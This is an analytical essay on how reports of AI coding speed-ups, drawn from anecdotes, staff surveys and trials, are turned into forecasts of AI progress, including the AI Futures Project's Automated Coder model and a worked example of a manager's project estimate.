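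### Did developers notice the change first?

Around December 2025, many experienced programmers reported that coding agents had suddenly become much more useful. These reports can be checked against later measurements.

| Date | Kind of evidence | What people reported or measured |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anecdote | Karpathy tries new coding agents and describes an earthquake in his profession |
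| January 2026 | Anecdote | Willison writes of an inflection point, and Dogan of a year's work in an hour |
| 27 January 2026 | Demonstration | A programmer and one agent produce a simple browser in three days |
| 10 February 2026 | Testimonial | Shumer says he was still guiding the model "a couple of months ago" and no longer has to |
| February 2026 | Trial | METR finds probable gains, but calls its data very weak evidence of their size |
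| April 2026 | Company records | AI use multiplies output by an estimated 1.46 at He's company |
| Mid-2026 | Company records | Code per person at Anthropic reaches eight times its old level, up from 2.5 times in late 2025 |

The most useful measurement comes from Demirer and colleagues, who found that early adopters' gains rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Willison and others described the same change, but this finding is based on records of what developers did rather than on their impressions.

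The study of He's company uses data up to April 2026, so nobody could have read it until at least three months after Willison's post. A manager who took the anecdotal reports seriously in January and spent a week trying the new agents on her own team's work would have learned about the change well before she could read any careful study of its effect on output.

Some measurements showed AI improving before the developers reported it. METR's time horizons had been rising for years, and Shumer could already cite them in his essay. The anecdotes added that the improvement had begun to matter in everyday programming. Readers have most reason to doubt that step, from benchmark gains to gains at work.

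Karpathy's report deserves more weight than Shumer's, because it went against the cautious view he had given two months earlier. But the reports were not independent. Programmers read the same posts and tried the same models. Many also have more free time for experiments around Christmas, which would have led to more stories of impressive results even if agents had not improved.

One success is also weak evidence of how often such reports are right. The impressions of developers in METR's first trial would have misled anyone who treated them as an early sign of rising productivity, and Shumer's 2024 announcement of Reflection 70B was a false alarm. *2025 in AI predictions* includes another, a claim that a new line of research would produce a small model as good as GPT-4 within six months. People now remember the reports from December 2025 because later data supported them, and few people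 keep track of the times when excited programmers turned out to be wrong.

An invented example shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose that coding agents improve sharply in 4 of 20 quarters, and that a wave of excited posts accompanies three of those four jumps. If waves also appear in 8 of the other 16 quarters, only 3 of the 11 waves coincide with a jump, so seeing a wave raises the chance of a jump from 20% to 27%, which is hardly worth acting on. If waves appear in only 2 of the other 16 quarters, 3 of the 5 waves coincide with a jump, and the chance rises to 60%.

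Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, but a researcher could start finding out now. She could choose 50 developers whose work she can observe, ask them every month whether agents have become much more useful since the last time, and record their answers before any measurements appear. She would also need to define a jump in advance, for example as a 20% rise in finished features per developer within three months. After a few years, she could count how many real jumps the developers noticed before they showed up in the measurements, and how many they missed.

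## How do reported speed-ups enter AI timeline models?

Some forecasters ask developers how much AI speeds them up and put the answers into formal models of when AI will reach a milestone. An error in those answers then becomes an error in the forecast date.

The simplest way to turn an uplift into a date is to divide the time the work would take without AI by the uplift. Work that would take five years without AI takes 2.5 years at an uplift of 2 and 3.8 years at an uplift of 1.3. If developers report an uplift of 2 but the true figure is 1.3, the forecast completion date will be 16 months too early, even if AI speeds up every part of the work.

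Forecasters usually also assume that uplift will grow. They project uplift minus 1, which is the extra work AI adds and is zero when AI makes no difference. If u is the uplift today and (u − 1) doubles every D months, the work finished after t months, measured in months of unaided work, is

t + (u − 1) × (D ÷ 0.693) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

Setting this equal to 60 gives the time needed for five years of unaided work:

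| Uplift today | It stays constant | (u − 1) doubles every 20 months | (u − 1) doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 46 months | 37 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 30 months | 24 months | 14 months |

A team whose AI speed-up starts at 1.3 times and rises quickly can finish before one whose speed-up stays at 2 times, so a forecaster needs the trend as well as the current figure.

### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

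On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published an update in which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead use reported uplift to predict when an AI company will have an "Automated Coder". They define this as an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

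Their earlier model relied on METR's time horizons. This was a serious weakness because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will steepen. In a discussion of the group's *Q1 2026 timelines update*, one participant said that a solid trend in coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) would be "significantly better". The August model can use any of three trends, which the group calls anchors: time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue.

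The forecasters base the revenue anchor on a guess at how much a company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. They then extrapolate from the past, when revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Commenters on the AI Futures Project update distrusted this anchor most. One pointed out that revenue could keep rising while capability stood still, because of pilot projects and generous financing.

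The forecasters prefer the uplift anchor. Its simple version needs only three inputs, and Kokotajlo's median estimates for them are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. For (uplift − 1) to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with time counted from mid-August 2026.

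| Inputs | Months to the milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 20 months | 85 | September 2033 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.3 today | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 44 | April 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The last two rows use figures from the update. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second trial, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today. The full model's median for an Automated Coder is 32.

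The full model gives earlier dates than this arithmetic, partly because its doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding. According to a reader who copied the results from the project's website, the uplift anchor gives a median date of October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. All the group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they don't allow for governments or companies slowing it down.

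Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three anchors gave similar dates. This agreement is some evidence, but the same three people chose the inputs for every anchor. They acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices, although they tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results. Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

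One reader objected that a speed-up, however large, doesn't show that a company could do without programmers. If AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, coding would be 20 times faster, but the company would finish nothing without those people. Another commenter replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. This seems reasonable for tracking progress, but it leaves the threshold of a 20-fold speed-up poorly supported.

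### Staff surveys inside AI companies

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic uses such surveys to judge whether its models are speeding up AI research enough to cross thresholds in its safety policy. The table of contents of one Anthropic system card (a report the company publishes with a new model) lists an "internal model use survey" among the tests of autonomy, alongside exercises such as training a language model and writing a compiler.

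Staff reported an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. So (uplift − 1) grew from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer.

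The two survey results aren't directly comparable. The first is a median from a survey of some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a Slack poll at Anthropic that METR says had 130 respondents. The choice of average can make a large difference. If five people answer 1.1, 1.2, 1.25, 3 and 10, the median is 1.25 and the geometric mean is 2.18. A forecaster who compared the first figure with the second would find more than two doublings of (uplift − 1) in the same set of answers.

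The trend also depends on which survey it starts from. In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers reported a productivity gain of 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. If the trend starts from that uplift of 1.5, the doubling time is 3.1 months instead of two. The respondents also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, so measuring their gain by speed may overstate its value.

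METR advises AI companies to define their survey question carefully and to ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may judge more accurately than the employees doing the work. Surveys for the system cards of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, so a few enthusiastic people could have changed the result considerably.

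In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure based on records of work rather than staff estimates of their own speed. Its staff sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that by August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

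This is probably better evidence than an employee's memory of who did the work, although the rater was Anthropic's own model. It doesn't measure uplift, because a task that Claude leads might take as long as before. If the 26% had once taken 26% of staff time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the overall uplift would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35. Savings on other tasks would raise the uplift, and time spent supervising would lower it.

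### When exaggeration cancels out

The AI Futures forecasters accept that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this needn't distort the doubling time. To calculate it, they use

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later (uplift − 1) ÷ earlier (uplift − 1))

If employees always exaggerate (uplift − 1) by the same factor, their reports still give the correct doubling time. The median value uplifts in METR's survey of technical workers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and an expected 2.5 for March 2027. So (uplift − 1) goes from 0.3 to 1 and then to 1.5, with a doubling time of about 7 months in the first year and about 20 in the second. If employees reported twice the true (uplift − 1), the true value went from 0.15 to 0.5 in the first year, and the doubling time is still about 7 months.

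The exaggeration still affects the forecast, because it makes today's uplift look closer to the milestone than it is. If today's (uplift − 1) is half the estimate, one more doubling is needed to reach the milestone. In Kokotajlo's simple model, that adds five months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

A bias that changes over time distorts the estimated doubling time much more than a constant bias does. Suppose METR's respondents were right about March 2025 but reported twice the true gain (uplift − 1) for March 2026. The true gain then rose only from 0.3 to 0.5, and its doubling time was 16 months. If they instead reported twice the true gain for 2025 and were right about 2026, the doubling time was 4.4 months.

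The bias is likely to change over time. Essays like Shumer's may make people more enthusiastic, and METR's first trial may make them more cautious. Reports of speed also overstate value more as AI improves. Suppose AI goes from doubling the speed at which METR's engineer, who writes documents and pull requests, completes the pull requests to making them five times faster. Her speed uplift rises from 1.5 to 3, and her value uplift from 1.41 to 2.24. If that improvement took a year, the gain (uplift minus 1) would have doubled every 6 months by her speed figures and every 7.6 months by her value figures.

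Measuring growth by doublings of (uplift − 1) doesn't work if true uplift began at or below 1. If uplift is exactly 1, (uplift − 1) is zero, and doubling zero never produces a gain. In METR's first trial, developers worked at 0.84 times their normal speed with AI, so (uplift − 1) was −0.16, and doubling it would mean that AI slowed them down even more. The measure therefore can't describe people going from losing time with AI to saving time, which can plainly happen.

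Starting values just above 1 also cause trouble, because small differences between them greatly change the estimated doubling time. If uplift reached 2 after a year, a starting value of 1.1 implies that the gain above 1 doubled every 3.6 months, while 1.01 implies every 1.8 months. No survey or trial so far could distinguish 1.1 from 1.01. Forecasters would do better to start the trend at a date when they are confident the gain was substantial, even though this leaves them a shorter history.

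### Does faster coding speed up AI progress?

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up coding doesn't show how much faster AI research is going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues from internal data that AI is already accelerating AI development. But *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, an article in Tom's Hardware, points out that the report doesn't separate AI's contribution from the effects of more computing power, more data and human research. Gary Marcus, quoted in the same article, objected that Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself.

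Anthropic doesn't treat a reported uplift of 4 as proof of a dramatic acceleration. In July 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, which is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion if much of the faster progress came from something other than AI's help, such as extra computing power. Todd likewise concluded in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

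Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the progress itself. He found a gap between benchmarks and real tasks at AI companies, which suggests that rising benchmark scores exaggerate how much more useful AI has become to researchers. According to the post *Over eight months of progress in two*, he also adjusted Mythos Preview's score to match public ones and found a less impressive jump. The post's author had not verified his analysis and noticed a possible error in it. If Naam is right about Mythos Preview, though, the AI Futures forecasters corrected too much for its lead over the trend. The doubling time from the staff surveys would then be shorter than 3.5 months, so scepticism about the benchmark makes the uplift trend look faster.

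Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how large the gains would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. In their model, better AI does more research, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. They ask whether this loop would keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or computing power. It would if

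return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first term is set to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. The second term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

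Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from Anthropic's reported uplift of 4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code came out in February 2025. If uplift was about 1 then and is 4 now, it grew by 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Growth of 15% per point would have required an uplift of more than 9.

They think 4 is very likely an overestimate, and research also depends on things other than labour, such as computing power for experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the constraint at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. So the evidence suggests that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself.

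However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. Kokotajlo's trend also implies a rising gain. The AI Futures Project puts the index's current growth at 15 points a year, or 6.25 points in five months. If (uplift − 1) doubles every five months, uplift grows by about 7% per point as it goes from 2 to 3, and by about 11% per point as it goes from 10 to 19. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the gain between 10 and 19 is 16% per point, just above the threshold. Staff surveys are far too rough to distinguish a doubling time of 3.5 months from one of five. Both calculations also treat coding uplift as research effort, which makes the threshold look easier to reach.

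Waiting to see whether progress speeds up won't quickly show whether AI improvements are amplifying themselves. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this amplification can start before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without it.

The effect on most employers also depends on which abilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. AI companies could then improve their algorithms ever faster while a hospital or law firm noticed little difference.

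### From one report to a forecast

A manager doesn't need a model of AI research to use a report of AI gains in her own planning. Suppose she is planning a new billing system that would take 24 months without AI, and an engineer at her company posts that an agent did a two-week job in two days. She wonders how much sooner the billing system will be ready.

In the post, the engineer claims a speed uplift of 5 on one job (ten working days divided by two). The manager, however, needs to forecast when customers will start using the billing system. If she simply divided 24 months by 5, she would expect that to happen in 4.8 months.

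To find the denominator, she asks how often the engineer had tried this. The engineer had given the agent eight similar jobs. Three went as well as the one in the post, taking two days each. The engineer spent half a day on each of the other five before giving up and doing them by hand. If every job takes ten days by hand, all eight would take 80 days without AI. With AI they took 3 × 2 + 5 × 10.5 = 58.5 days, an uplift of 1.37.

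The reported speed-up needs correcting for self-assessment because the ten days were the engineer's guess. She has records of the five jobs she did by hand, which took six days each. At that rate, all eight jobs would have taken 48 days without AI. They took 38.5 with it, an uplift of 1.25. The agent may have failed at the harder jobs, in which case the three it completed would have taken less than six days each by hand, and even 1.25 is too high.

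Reliability and organisational limits reduce the estimated speed-up. One of the agent's three successes later needed two days of repairs, which lowers the uplift to 1.19. Coding is only 40% of the billing project, and the rest is agreeing on requirements, review, testing and staff training. If AI speeds up only the coding, the project takes 22.5 months.

| Estimate based on | Uplift on coding | Project length |
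|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 5 | 4.8 months |
| All eight jobs | 1.37 | 17.6 months |
| Recorded times by hand | 1.25 | 19.3 months |
| Repairs as well | 1.19 | 20.3 months |
| AI speeding up only the coding | 1.19 | 22.5 months |

The forecast needs a wide range because eight jobs by one engineer are a small sample, and agents will probably improve during the project. If coding becomes three times as fast and everything else 1.3 times as fast, the project takes about 14 months. If AI slows coding down as much as it did in METR's first trial, the project takes 26 months, or 32 if it also overruns by a quarter, as the company's projects often do. She might therefore forecast 22 months, with a range of 14 to 32. Professional forecasters also adjust for what their models leave out. Halstead, for example, thought the AI Futures model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was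 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

The manager writes down what would change her forecast. Over the next three months, her engineers will toss a coin to choose which jobs to give the agent. If they measure an uplift of at least 2 and reviews take no longer than before, she will shorten her forecast to about 19 months. If the review queue doubles, she will lengthen it, even if coding gets faster. By Bayes' rule, another impressive post should hardly move her estimate if she would expect to see one whether or not the project was going to finish early.
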